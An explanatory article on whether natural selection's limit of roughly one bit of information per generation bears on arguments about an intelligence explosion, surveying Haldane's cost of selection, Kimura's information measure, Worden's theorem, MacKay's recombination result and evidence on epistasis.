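# Evolution's limit on information gained per generation, as an argument about an intelligence explosion

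## The argument in outline, and the biology and information theory it uses

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also uses the term for loops whose gains soon die out, so recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion.

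How fast an explosion would go depends partly on how hard it is to get from one level of intelligence to the next, and some writers on AI have looked for evidence in human evolution. They start from a claim in theoretical biology, that natural selection can add only about one bit of information to a species' genome per generation, and reason from it to the size of the step between apes and people. In full, the argument has five steps:

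1. Natural selection adds at most a few bits of information, and perhaps only one, to a species' genome in each generation.
2. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate living humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees.
3. Little genetic information therefore separates the two species. At one bit per generation it would fit in a computer file of a few tens of kilobytes.
4. The step from ape to human intelligence was therefore a small one for a designer, or else the process that took it was weak.
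5. AI might therefore cross the same gap quickly.

Each half of step 4 supports a different argument about AI. If few bits of design separate an ape's brain from a person's, engineers who have built something like an ape's brain have little left to add. If evolution was a weak process, gaining only about a bit per generation, engineers with a stronger process could make the same gains in far less time.

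In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates a limit of a few bits per generation that he first published in 1995, and concludes that the human brain contains very little design that other primates' brains lack. His interest is in the evolution of language. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) brought the one-bit limit to readers concerned with AI. In *Information theory and FOOM*, Goetz (2009) argued from other genetic evidence that a little extra information had produced a great deal of intelligence in evolution, and that AI might therefore advance explosively ("foom", in the slang of that debate).

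A critic can dispute any one step of the argument without disputing the others. The rate of about one bit per generation comes from mathematical models, and other models give different rates. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which a sexual species can gain information thousands of times faster. Worden replies that its assumptions fit no living species.

Estimates of the number of generations vary much less than estimates of the rate. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Allendorf and Ryman (2026), in *Generation Length*, point to an estimate of 7 to 8 million years that agrees better with the fossils, and give the average age of parents at the birth of their young as about 27 years in humans and 25 in chimpanzees. Together, these figures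 give a range of about 200,000 to 325,000 generations.

Even if the rate and the number of generations are settled, the conclusion that little information separates humans from chimpanzees holds only if the models count the information that makes the two genomes differ. Concluding from this that the step was small or the process weak requires some link between the number of bits in a design and the work of finding it. The last inference, about AI, requires evolution and AI development to be alike in the relevant respects. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they are not, because evolution searched over brains that each began learning from scratch and took billions of learning steps before evolution took one, and nobody trains AI that way.

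### Genes, selection and chance

DNA is a long molecule that carries genetic information as a sequence of four chemical units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. It has two strands, and because A pairs with T and C with G, the sequence of one strand determines that of the other. An organism's full DNA sequence is its genome, which in humans is about 3 billion base pairs long. A locus is a position in the genome. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually codes for a protein. Alleles are the different versions of a sequence that occur at one locus. An allele can be as short as a single base, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*. A person inherits two alleles at each locus, one from each parent.

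New alleles come from mutation, in which copying errors swap one base for another, delete bases or duplicate a stretch of sequence. Yudkowsky puts the rate in mammals at roughly one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is about 30 new errors in each copy of a human genome. Most mutations are neutral or harmful.

Recombination reshuffles existing alleles. When a parent makes an egg or sperm cell, the chromosomes from the parent's own mother and father exchange segments, so each child gets a new mixture. This can bring together in one descendant two useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Without recombination, the second mutation would have to arise again among the descendants of whoever had the first.

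In population genetics, fitness is the number of offspring that an individual of a given type can expect to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics*, natural selection occurs when some variants out-reproduce others because they are better adapted to the environment. If their advantage is at least partly genetic, the alleles behind it become more common. An allele reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it and the alternatives have died out.

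An allele can also reach fixation by chance. Some individuals leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and in a finite population this makes allele frequencies change at random, which is called genetic drift. In a Macmillan textbook tutorial, two alleles start out equally common in a small population, and by generation 20 drift alone has fixed one and eliminated the other. This happens sooner in smaller populations.

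Drift also destroys useful alleles. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, model a population of 40 in which a single individual carries a new allele that raises fitness by 5 per cent. If the allele had no effect, its chance of fixation would be 1 in 40, because each of the 40 copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all the later ones. With the 5 per cent advantage, Motoo Kimura's standard formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10. The population therefore loses the allele about nine times out of ten, usually while it is still rare.

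The simplest assumption about how genes combine is additive fitness, in which each gene contributes its own amount regardless of the others. Epistasis is when the effect of one gene depends on which others are present. Worden gives the example of a chain of chemical reactions in a cell, each needing its own enzyme. A better enzyme for one reaction is useless if another reaction in the chain has failed.

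### The bit as an answer in a guessing game

Suppose one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 16 and another has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good first question is whether the number is above 8, because either answer rules out half the candidates. Continuing to halve the candidates leaves four, then two, then one, so four questions always suffice. Each answer provides one bit, so specifying the number takes four bits. In general, it takes log₂ M bits to single out one of M equally likely possibilities, which is about 10 bits for a thousand possibilities and 20 for a million. Yudkowsky similarly defines the bit as "the ability to eliminate half the possibilities".

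A question yields less information on average when one answer is much more likely than the other. "Is it 7?" yields all four bits if the answer is yes, but that happens only one time in sixteen. A "no" rules out a single candidate and yields less than a tenth of a bit. On average, the question yields about a third of a bit.

The same measure works for populations. In an example from Worden, half the members of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while every member of another has blue. The second species has one more bit of information about eye color, because all its members have one of two colors that are equally common in the first. If blue-eyed individuals survive better, selection can take a population from the first state to the second over many generations.

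Drift could produce the same blue-eyed population, but then its eye colour would not indicate which colour was better. Information that selection creates is about what it takes to survive and reproduce in a particular place. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, illustrate this with a cactus, from which an observer can infer that the climate is probably dry. *Fruit of Preterition*, a recent tutorial that connects the classic results, describes selection as a noisy channel from the environment to the population, like a crackling telephone line.

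### Capacity, selected information and difficulty

People in this debate use "information" to mean both the storage capacity of DNA and what selection has put there, and they sometimes treat either as a measure of how hard the result was to find. These three quantities can differ enormously.

Storage capacity is the easiest to work out. Identifying which of the four possible bases is at a position takes two yes-or-no questions, so each position can hold 2 bits. Three billion positions can hold 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. A random sequence of the same length has the same capacity, so raw differences between genomes are a poor guide to what selection has done. Yoo and colleagues found that about a tenth of the sequence in each ape lineage, 327 million bases on average, lies in regions that differ structurally from the other apes. At 2 bits per base, that is more than 80 megabytes,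 roughly two or three thousand times what selection could have supplied at one bit per generation since the human–chimpanzee split. But those regions include much repetitive DNA, and mutation and drift can change a sequence without selection.

Hledík and colleagues define the information that selection has put into a genome by comparing evolution with selection to evolution without it. If the same history were run many times under identical conditions, a position where selection strongly favours one base would have that base in every run, and it counts for 2 bits. A position that selection doesn't influence would vary from run to run, and it counts for 0 bits. At many positions selection makes some bases only somewhat more likely than others, and a large number of these positions together may make up a single bit. Hledík and colleagues think the total for the human genome is probably far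 below its capacity of 6 billion bits.

Peck and Waxman reject one way of estimating how much information selection has put into a genome, which is to count the positions at which a change would do harm. For humans, this method counts at least 7 per cent of the sequence, or 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. They show the problem using a standard model in which a population starts from a random genome and accepts beneficial mutations one at a time until no single change would improve it. In a genome of 5 million positions without epistasis, selection has to change about three quarters of the positions, and the population ends with the best genome possible. With maximum epistasis, evolution gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, and nearly all of the final genome is still the original random sequence. Any further change would do harm in both cases, so the method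 gives 10 million bits for each.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a similar difficulty in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He imagined a program in which many bits arise at random, many others follow mechanically from earlier ones, and the programmer can choose only a limited number. The finished program could contain far more working bits than the programmer chose. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. A gene can duplicate, for instance, and the copy can take on a different function, so a limit on the information that selection adds per generation does not limit the number of bases that change.

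He maintained that there is a separate limit on how many meaningful bases a species can protect from mutation, and had estimated it at 25 megabytes. Computer simulations did not support that calculation, according to a later summary on LessWrong, a discussion site. This kind of limit, a complexity bound, differs from a speed limit. A genome might gain information slowly and still have plenty of room, or it might be full and keep replacing old information with new.

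Worden measures the information in the bodies and behaviour of a species, as in the example of eye colour, rather than in its DNA, and holds that this information has no simple relation to the number of bits in the genome.

The same amount of information can be easy or hard to find, depending on the feedback available during the search. A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 settings, so specifying the right one takes about 13 bits. Someone trying settings blindly will need about 5,000 attempts on average, but if the lock clicks whenever a single wheel is in the right place, 40 attempts are enough. Additive fitness resembles the lock that clicks, because each improvement raises fitness on its own, while strong epistasis can make evolution's problem more like the lock without clicks.

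Worden makes a comparable calculation for a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design. The chance of getting all 40 right at once is about one in a trillion, so he concludes that such an organ must evolve in stages. It could evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each with a chance of one in sixteen, provided that every stage is useful by itself. The number of bits does not show how hard the same organ would be for a human to design. In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a longer study of intelligence explosions, Yudkowsky listed evolutionary difficulty, human-engineering difficulty and AI-engineering difficulty as three separate curves and called them "almost certainly different".

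## Counting survivors: why selection might add only about one bit per generation

The simplest derivation of the speed limit requires only counting offspring. Suppose each pair of parents has four young and the population stays the same size. On average, two of the four must die or fail to breed. If selection determines which two, it halves the pool of candidates for the next generation, which supplies one bit. In Yudkowsky's version, each pair has 16 young and two survive. Selection then keeps one candidate in eight, which is three halvings, or three bits.

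In general, if there are k offspring for every parent, one in k survives to breed and the limit is log₂ k bits per generation. The limit grows very slowly with k, because each extra bit requires twice as many offspring.

| Offspring per pair | Share that survives to breed | Limit in bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| 64 | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
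| 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20 |

These figures are ceilings, because some deaths are due to chance. If a cow steps on a seedling, its death carries no information about which genes are better. Many mammals have more than four young per pair, but Yudkowsky put their selection pressure at roughly one bit per generation because selection does not reliably favor the fittest. The ceiling also depends on what counts as an offspring. One reader of his essay wanted to include failed conceptions and infant deaths, and suggested a human total of eight to twelve for every two survivors, which would raise the ceiling to between 2 and 2.6 bits.

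### Why the limit applies to the whole gene pool

Counting survivors shows how severely selection culls a population. How this limits information is easiest to see in a species that reproduces asexually, where each offspring copies its parent's whole genome. Suppose ten loci each have a good and a bad allele, equally common and distributed independently. One individual in 1,024 then has all ten good alleles. If that type takes over the population, selection has picked one of two equally common alleles at each of ten loci, which amounts to ten bits.

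With two offspring per parent, the best type can at most double its share of the population in a generation, and only if all its offspring survive. Going from 1 in 1,024 to the whole population takes ten doublings, so gaining ten bits takes at least ten generations. With eight offspring per parent, the share can grow eightfold each generation, and the same change takes a little over three generations.

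This limit doesn't depend on population size. Selection removes many more individuals from a population of a million than from a population of a thousand, but all those deaths contribute to the same doubling. LessWrong's summary of the debate says that if the average survivor comes from a litter of 16, the three bits are for the whole species, not for each couple.

Alleles also compete for the available selection. Yudkowsky imagines one mutation that gives its carriers 50 per cent more offspring and another that gives them 1 per cent more. An organism with only the first will usually leave more descendants than one with only the second, so the weaker mutation makes little progress while the stronger one is spreading.

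The doubling argument works because parents pass on the winning combination of alleles whole. In a sexual species, recombination breaks combinations up, so ten good alleles can spread separately and come together later. The main dispute is whether the limit still holds in that case.

### Haldane's count of deaths

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived a limit of this kind in 1957 by adding up the deaths that natural selection requires. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) describes his reasoning and the later corrections to it.

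Suppose an allele has frequency p in a population of N, and individuals without it run an extra risk s of dying. There are (1 − p)N such individuals, so selection causes s(1 − p)N extra deaths in that generation. Haldane called these selective deaths, and he also counted offspring that less fertile parents never had. In the simplest case, selective deaths total about N × ln(1/p₀) as the allele spreads from a starting frequency p₀ to fixation. This total doesn't depend on s, because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but takes fewer generations.

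For an allele that starts at 1 in 10,000, selective deaths total about nine times the population. The total is about 18 times the population in a typical species with two copies of each gene, and Haldane allowed for 20 to 30. He then estimated, from the little evidence available, that most species could sustain selective deaths of only about 10 per cent of the population each generation. If each replacement requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population, one allele could replace another only once every 300 generations. The human line would have had time for roughly 700 to 1,100 replacements since it split from the chimpanzee line.

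This limit seemed too low because proteins in different species differed by more changes than it allowed, a problem that became known as Haldane's dilemma. Kimura's neutral theory proposed that most of the changes had no effect on fitness, so the limit did not apply to them. More recent work suggests that selection may have driven a large share of the changes, which reopens the question of whether Haldane's limit was right.

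Warren Ewens found that Haldane had wrongly compared the average member of the population with an ideal individual that carried every useful allele then spreading. When many alleles are spreading at once, such an individual almost certainly doesn't exist. In a population of a million, the fittest member is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. With that figure and alleles that each give a 1 per cent advantage, Ewens's method allows one allele to replace another about every 20 generations.

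Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately derived the limit without using the ideal individual. In their models each adult has k offspring, and selection can remove only the surplus over one. The minimum time between replacements is ln(1/p₀)/ln k generations, where p₀ is the starting frequency. For k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10 per cent, and a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000, the minimum is 97 generations.

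Their formula is equivalent to counting survivors. An allele that goes from 1 in 10,000 to fixation increases its share 10,000-fold, which is a little over 13 doublings, or 13 bits. Over 97 generations, that is about 0.14 bits per generation, or log₂ 1.1. With two offspring per adult, the same formula gives exactly one bit per generation.

Matheson and colleagues also checked the 10 per cent figure against an experiment that grew 517 genetic types of thale cress under eight combinations of location, water and crowding. Selective deaths made up between 8.5 and 95 per cent of all deaths, with the highest share in dry, crowded pots in Madrid. These were not natural conditions, and thale cress produces far more offspring than an ape, so the experiment doesn't provide a better figure for human evolution, but it does show that Haldane's cap is not a general law. They also conclude that no general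 formula for the speed limit exists when selection acts at more than one stage of life. For example, a mature tree that dies leaves fewer seeds but also opens a gap where saplings can grow, so better survival among saplings partly offsets the loss.

### Kimura's conversion into bits

Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) converted Haldane's cost of selection into an amount of information. It defined the genetic information in a result as the negative logarithm of the probability that the result would arise by chance. Without selection, an allele's chance of fixation equals its current frequency, so when selection fixes an allele that started at frequency p₀, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits.

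Haldane's cost per member of the population was ln(1/p₀), which is the same quantity in different units. Kimura could therefore show that the rate of gain is proportional to what he called the substitutional load, the loss of fitness that a population bears while better alleles replace worse ones. Writing the load as L, the conversion between the two logarithms gives:

information gained per generation = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits

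Kimura took L to be 0.199, which he derived from a theory in which evolution minimises the total genetic burden on a population. This gives an estimated usual rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, which a species under heavier selection could exceed. MacKay read Kimura as setting a maximum of one bit per generation, on the assumption that a generation is the time a population takes to double.

Kimura estimated that, at the standard rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. This estimate implies an average generation of about a year and a half.

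Kimura, however, measures information from an allele's starting frequency, so his total can exceed what the DNA can store. An allele that replaces its rival from a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000 counts as 13 bits, even if the two differ by a single base, which can store only 2 bits. If every replacement had started from that frequency and changed a single base, his 100 million bits would represent about 7.5 million replacements and at most 15 million bits of DNA sequence. Hledík and colleagues also consider a locus where mutation has gone back and forth between two alleles for so long that the starting frequency no longer matters. By their measure, selection can keep at most one bit in the genotype at that locus.

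Kimura later derived a different limit, which does depend on population size. *Limitations of Darwinian Selection in a Finite Population* (Kimura 1995) finds that the number of loci at which favourable mutations can spread at the same time must be less than −(Nₑ/2) ln(1 − L), where L is the load and Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of genetic drift. With an effective size of 10,000 and a load of one half, the limit is about 3,500 loci. This limit is a number of loci, not a rate in bits, so it does not directly contradict the one-bit limit. But it implies that favourable mutations can spread at more loci at once in a larger population, which the survivor count gave no reason to expect. Hledík and colleagues argue that the older limits were so strict because the models behind them left out chance.

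### Worden's theorem

Robert Worden's 1995 paper, which John Maynard Smith refereed, set out to show that the limit holds in realistic populations, with sexual reproduction, finite numbers and partly isolated groups. The limit applies to what Worden calls genetic information in the phenotype, where the phenotype is an organism's body and behaviour.

The measure depends on how narrowly a trait is distributed across a species. If two species both average 50 kilograms, but the standard deviation is 10 kilograms in the first and 5 in the second, the second has one more bit of information about weight. A species' total is the sum of these contributions over all measurable traits. The total is only meaningful for comparing two species or two generations, since a biologist can always find another trait to measure.

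Under the theorem, this total cannot rise faster than about log₂ k bits per generation over the long run, where k is again the number of offspring per parent. Worden puts this limit at typically a few bits per generation. All the traits under selection share it, including those of the immune system, the limbs and the brain, so the limit for any one part is typically a small fraction of a bit. In *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, Worden allows the brain at most 0.1 bits per generation. He uses that figure to estimate that human and chimpanzee brains differ by less than 5 kilobytes of design information.

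Worden's proof starts with asexual reproduction and no mutation, where only differential survival changes the population and the limit is easy to show. He then argues that mutation can only slow evolution, because harmful mutations undo earlier gains and useful ones take time to appear. Most of the paper tries to extend the limit to sexual reproduction and uneven populations. He concedes that the mathematics is not rigorous and that he may have overlooked some complication, but he expects any error to be small compared with the other factors that slow evolution.

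The limit applies to the long-term average, and Worden describes how a species could exceed it for a while. If a single gene switched off eye development in moles while the genes for building eyes remained intact, descendants that returned to the surface could regain eyes, a complex organ, within a few generations.

He also works out how fast his 40-bit sense organ could evolve if each of its ten stages raised fitness by 2 per cent. The type with the right design for a given stage starts as one individual in 16 and needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages in succession take 1,300 generations, so the species gains 0.03 bits per generation. The 2 per cent advantage explains most of this rate, because a type whose share grows by 2 per cent per generation gains log₂ 1.02, or 0.029 bits, each generation.

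One problem with the measure is that a species whose members all have brown eyes scores the same as one whose members all have blue eyes, because eye colour is uniform in both. If a mutation for blue eyes appeared in the brown-eyed species and spread to every member, the score would end where it began, however useful blue eyes were. In the sense-organ example, Worden instead measures how improbable the design would be by chance, which is close to Kimura's definition. The two approaches agree when selection narrows variation that is already common, but they can disagree completely about new mutations, which matter a great deal over millions of years.

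### Selection pressure, competition and sex

In *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Tim Tyler objects that the limit depends on the logarithm of selection pressure, which is not tightly limited because some organisms produce enormous numbers of young. He reports Worden's figure for mammals as 3 bits, but argues that even in mammals selection can act among sperm, changing gene frequencies without any animal dying or failing to breed.

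Tyler is right that the limit is not a universal constant, but his objection is much weaker because the information gained grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If selection could pick the single best of a hundred million sperm, it would add about 27 bits. Such selection could act only on genes whose effects show in the sperm, which would exclude most genes for building a brain. Tyler also criticizes Worden for ignoring cultural inheritance, which helped make people so capable but adds nothing to the genome.

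MacKay objected to how Worden's model treats competition. In that model, he wrote, "one's genotype determines one's probability of having children absolutely", so an animal slightly fitter than its rivals is only slightly more likely to breed. MacKay's own model uses truncation selection, which ranks the population by fitness and lets only the top half breed, so a slight advantage can decide whether an animal near the middle breeds. Worden calls this a red herring that makes little difference to his result.

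For asexual species Worden seems to be right, and MacKay's results support him. With truncation selection and mutation but no recombination, MacKay's population also gains no more than about one bit per generation. At most, all the best type's offspring survive, whether survival depends on rank or on a fixed probability. MacKay gets his much faster rates only when he adds recombination.

Worden devoted most of his proof to recombination, though Tyler accuses him of neglecting it. The simulations that failed to support Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte estimate give a reason to doubt that part of the proof. In them, a sexual population mated at random, each pair had four young, and only the fitter half bred, which is exactly one bit of selection. In Wei Dai's version of the program, the population could maintain far more information than Yudkowsky had derived from the one-bit rate. That result bears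 on the complexity bound and not directly on the speed limit, but the LessWrong summary still concluded that Worden's result must be wrong or need some further assumption.

The trouble may be that Worden has his 2 per cent steps spread one after another. If a thousand alleles, each with an independent 2 per cent advantage, instead spread through a sexual population at the same time, the species gains about 29 bits per generation while they are still uncommon, nearly ten times the figure for mammals. As Ewens pointed out in reply to Haldane, no individual needs to have all the alleles. One that did would need some 400 million times as many surviving offspring as an individual with none, which is impossible. Most individuals would carry a similar number, so their fitness would differ only modestly.

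Nei and Felsenstein's formula rules this case out because it separately counts the deaths needed for each allele to spread. Maynard Smith had argued in reply to Haldane that one death can count towards the spread of many alleles, since an individual that dies for lack of fitness often lacks several useful alleles. He too used a model in which the less fit half of the population dies. Matheson and colleagues point out that he also assumed the survivors could always produce enough young to restore the population, so it is unclear how much that assumption contributed to the faster evolution in his model.

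## Recombination: how sex could raise the rate to the square root of genome size

MacKay started from Maynard Smith's model, in which the less fit half of the population dies in every generation, and calculated the effect of this culling in asexual and sexual species. The calculation also appears as a chapter of his textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (MacKay 2002).

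In the model, each individual has a genome of G positions, each either good or bad. Fitness is the number of good positions, so it is additive. In each generation, a population of N produces 2N young, and truncation selection keeps the N fittest. An asexual parent has two young, which differ from it only by mutation. Sexual parents pair off at random, and each pair has four young. At each position, a child inherits from either parent with equal probability.

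A random genome has about half its positions right. MacKay worked out how long a population takes to go from that to having every position right.

### Mutation alone

An asexual population needs mutation to give selection something to choose between, but most mutations do damage. Suppose its genomes are 75 per cent correct. A random change then spoils a good position three times out of four and repairs a bad one only one time in four. If each of the young has k changes on average, they lose k/2 good positions on average. The changes also make the young differ from one another, and once that variation has settled to a steady level, keeping the better half raises the average by about √k positions. The net gain per generation is therefore:

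√k − k/2

With one change per genome, the population gains half a position per generation, which is the best it can do. With 100 changes, selection adds 10 positions but mutation removes 50.

As genomes improve, a larger share of changes are harmful. If f is the share of positions that are correct, the best possible gain is 1/(8(f − ½)) positions per generation. This gain is more than one position only while f is below 62.5 per cent, and it falls to about a quarter of a position when nearly every position is correct.

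MacKay converts positions into bits much as Kimura did. A good allele that spreads from half the population to all of it counts as one bit. Going from half the positions correct to all of them adds G/2 correct positions and gains G bits, so each extra correct position is worth about two bits. Mutation alone therefore gains about one bit per generation when 75 per cent of positions are correct and half a bit when nearly all are, in line with Kimura and Worden.

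For a genome of 10,000 positions, the climb takes about 10,000 generations if the mutation rate is always optimal, and about 13,900 if it stays fixed at one change per four genomes. MacKay also gives a rougher figure of 2G, or 20,000, which would be right if the population improved at its slow final rate throughout.

### Variation without the damage

Recombination produces variation without lowering the average number of correct positions in the genome. If two parents each have 5,000 of 10,000 positions right, in random places, then both are right at about 2,500 positions, both are wrong at about 2,500, and they differ at about 5,000. A child inherits the 2,500 that both parents have right and has an even chance of being right at each of the 5,000 where they differ, so on average it has 5,000 right, the same as its parents.

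By chance, children of the same couple inherit different numbers of correct positions, with a standard deviation of about 35, the same as for the number of heads in 5,000 coin flips. Differences between couples raise the standard deviation to about 39 across all the young. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping that half adds about 31 correct positions in one generation.

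The square root in MacKay's result comes from the coin flips, because their standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. In general:

gain per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(f(1 − f)G) positions

The constant is √(2/(π + 2)). By this formula, a population that starts with half its positions right needs about 2.5√G generations to get them all right. For 10,000 positions, that is about 252 generations, about 40 times faster than mutation alone at its best.

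MacKay's text gives a time twice as long, which would be 504 generations here, but for a population that starts with every position wrong. Recombination could not begin to improve such a population, because there would be no good alleles to reshuffle. He tested the theory by simulating 1,000 individuals with 1,000 positions each, starting with half the positions right, and average fitness followed the formula closely.

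The doubling argument does not apply here because the perfect genome does not exist at the start. In a random population of a million, the best individual would have about 5,245 of the 10,000 positions right. Recombination assembles the perfect genome from alleles that were already common.

The population also has to be large enough. In a small one, drift can eliminate the good allele at some positions, and recombination cannot bring it back. MacKay found that his formula fits poorly when N is below about √G, which is 100 individuals for 10,000 positions. He cites a stricter condition from Baum and colleagues, under which such losses are unlikely if N is about √G × (log G)². With natural logarithms, that is about 8,500 individuals for 10,000 positions and 190,000 for a million. Worden cites an estimate that the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens* was around 10,000. A population of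 that size could still gain information quickly at a million positions, but it would probably lose many good alleles.

### Correct positions and transmitted bits

Yudkowsky found MacKay's mathematics hard to reconcile with the idea that killing half the population supplies one bit. In the discussion under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Wei Dai posed a puzzle he thought might be related.

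Alice is taking an exam of M true-or-false questions and knows none of the answers. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. Sending the answer to one question would raise her expected score by half a mark. He can help her more by telling her whether more of the answers are "true" or "false", so that she can give the more common answer every time. Wei Dai put the benefit at half the square root of M, which is the standard deviation of the number of true answers. The average benefit is slightly lower, about 0.4√M. In an exam of 10,000 questions, one bit therefore raises her expected score by about 40 marks.

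The trick works even if the teacher has set equal numbers of true and false answers. Alice and Bob can agree beforehand on a random list of answers, and Bob then uses his bit to tell her whether to follow the list or flip every answer on it.

Alice's chance of being right on any one question has risen from 50 per cent to 50.4 per cent, and she doesn't know which answers are the extra correct ones. An answer that is right 50.4 per cent of the time carries about 0.00005 bits, so over 10,000 questions she has received less than half a bit, not 40 bits. This is no more than Bob sent.

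The same distinction applies to genomes. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by selectively breeding fruit flies. A colleague outside catches one of the released flies and reads the message from its genome. The information that selection has put into the genome is what the colleague can recover from that one fly. If he could catch all the flies, he might learn much more. MacKay notes that in a large enough population, a majority vote at each position would reveal nearly the whole target after one generation.

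Applying Watkins's measure to MacKay's formula, with 10,000 positions and a population that starts half right, gives the following:

| Generation | Correct positions | Bits by MacKay's approximate measure | Bits readable from one genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,031 | 62 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5,312 | 620 | 28 |
| 50 | 6,534 | 3,070 | 690 |
| 100 | 7,920 | 5,840 | 2,620 |
| 252 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

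The first generation is like the examination. It adds 31 correct positions but only about 0.3 bits to a single genome. By the tenth generation, one genome holds 28 bits, where a limit of one bit per generation would allow ten. At the end it holds 10,000 bits, where the limit would allow 252. The two measures differ greatly in when the gains appear, but this model exceeds the one-bit limit on both.

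Bob's message can take only two values, while selection can pick half of a population in an enormous number of ways. According to MacKay, that choice can convey at most 2N bits per generation. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might learn that much from a carefully chosen half, but that not all of the information would end up in the allele frequencies. He was right, since 2N is only an upper limit. With a thousand individuals, that limit is well above the rates in the table.

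Watkins also concludes that sex allows a genome to hold much more information when the mutation rate is low. His analysis assumes that offspring can inherit each position in the genome from a different parent, which he concedes is not fully realistic. When he simulated ordinary two-parent sex, the capacity was somewhat lower.

The result also shows where Worden's 1995 proof may go wrong. In a passage that Wei Dai quoted, Worden argues that crossing reduces one measure of genotype information, and he treats this as a "powerful plausibility argument" that crossing cannot help a species beat the limit. But selection tends to leave a population with similar scores, and by breaking up good combinations, crossing restores the spread that selection uses in the next generation.

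### Whether fitness adds up

Worden claims that MacKay's model fits no living species, mainly because it assumes that fitness is strictly additive. He also says that MacKay never defines his measure of information, but the textbook defines it with a formula based on Kimura's.

How well a protein works depends on how its whole chain folds, so fitness is not a sum over single DNA bases. If it were, Worden points out, a protein would work equally well after its gene lost any good base and gained one elsewhere. Fitness is not a sum over whole genes either. In his example of a chain of chemical reactions, it is, at the very least, a product of the genes' contributions, so it falls to zero if any one contribution is zero.

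MacKay's result does not change merely because good positions multiply an animal's chance of survival instead of adding to it. Truncation selection uses only the ranking. If each good position multiplies the chance of survival by 1.01, an animal with more good positions still ranks above one with fewer, so the same half of the population breeds and the rate is unchanged.

A factor of zero is more serious, but how much more depends on how common the working alleles already are. Suppose a process needs two enzymes, and 90 per cent of genomes have a working version of each. The process then works in 81 per cent of genomes. Although the two genes interact completely, adding up their separate average effects accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in whether the process works, which geneticists call the additive part. If only 10 per cent of genomes have a working version of each enzyme, the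 additive part falls to 18 per cent.

MacKay and Worden can therefore both be right about different stages of evolution. Many small variants may improve an organ almost independently, as MacKay assumes, once most of a population has a working version. Worden's case is a new organ that needs several rare parts at once, when few individuals have enough of the parts for selection to favour any one of them.

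Some evidence from plants supports MacKay for existing variation. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, concludes that most genetic variance remains additive even when genes interact, and that the additive part is largely enough to predict the response to selection. For most traits, these interactions increased the additive variance on average, which should speed up the response, but they reduced it at particular combinations of allele frequencies. The study covers traits in one species, and a predictable response in a trait does not show that thousands of positions contribute to fitness independently.

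According to *Estimating directional epistasis*, epistasis speeds up the response to selection when selection favours alleles that strengthen each other's effects, and slows it when selection favours alleles that weaken them. In a simulation in *Family-based selection*, interactions between pairs of positions slowed the response, and stronger interactions slowed it more, but after 100 generations the population had reached a similar level with or without the interactions.

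Other results suggest that the number of positions in MacKay's formula should be much smaller than the number in the genome. In *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, Forneris, Vitezica and colleagues (2017) used real fruit-fly sequences to study selection under strong epistasis. Nearly all the response to selection came from a few loci with large effects.

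*Genome-wide signatures of synergistic epistasis during parallel adaptation* describes how a Baltic Sea copepod, a small crustacean, adapted to less salty water. Selection changed the frequency of 121 blocks of DNA, but separate populations changed in such similar ways that the blocks behaved like 20 or fewer independent alleles. If 20 is the right number for MacKay's formula, the square root falls from 11 to about 4.5. The comparison is loose because the study measured how similar the responses were, not how much information the species gained.

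In one of his own simulations of interactions, MacKay grouped positions into pairs and counted a pair as good only when its two members differed. When both states are equally common, neither is better on average, so selection has no additive variation to act on. The sexual population did worse than the asexual one at first because crossover kept splitting good pairs. It overtook the asexual population later because it was better at removing harmful mutations. Worden concedes too much in saying that the fast result survived all of MacKay's tests.

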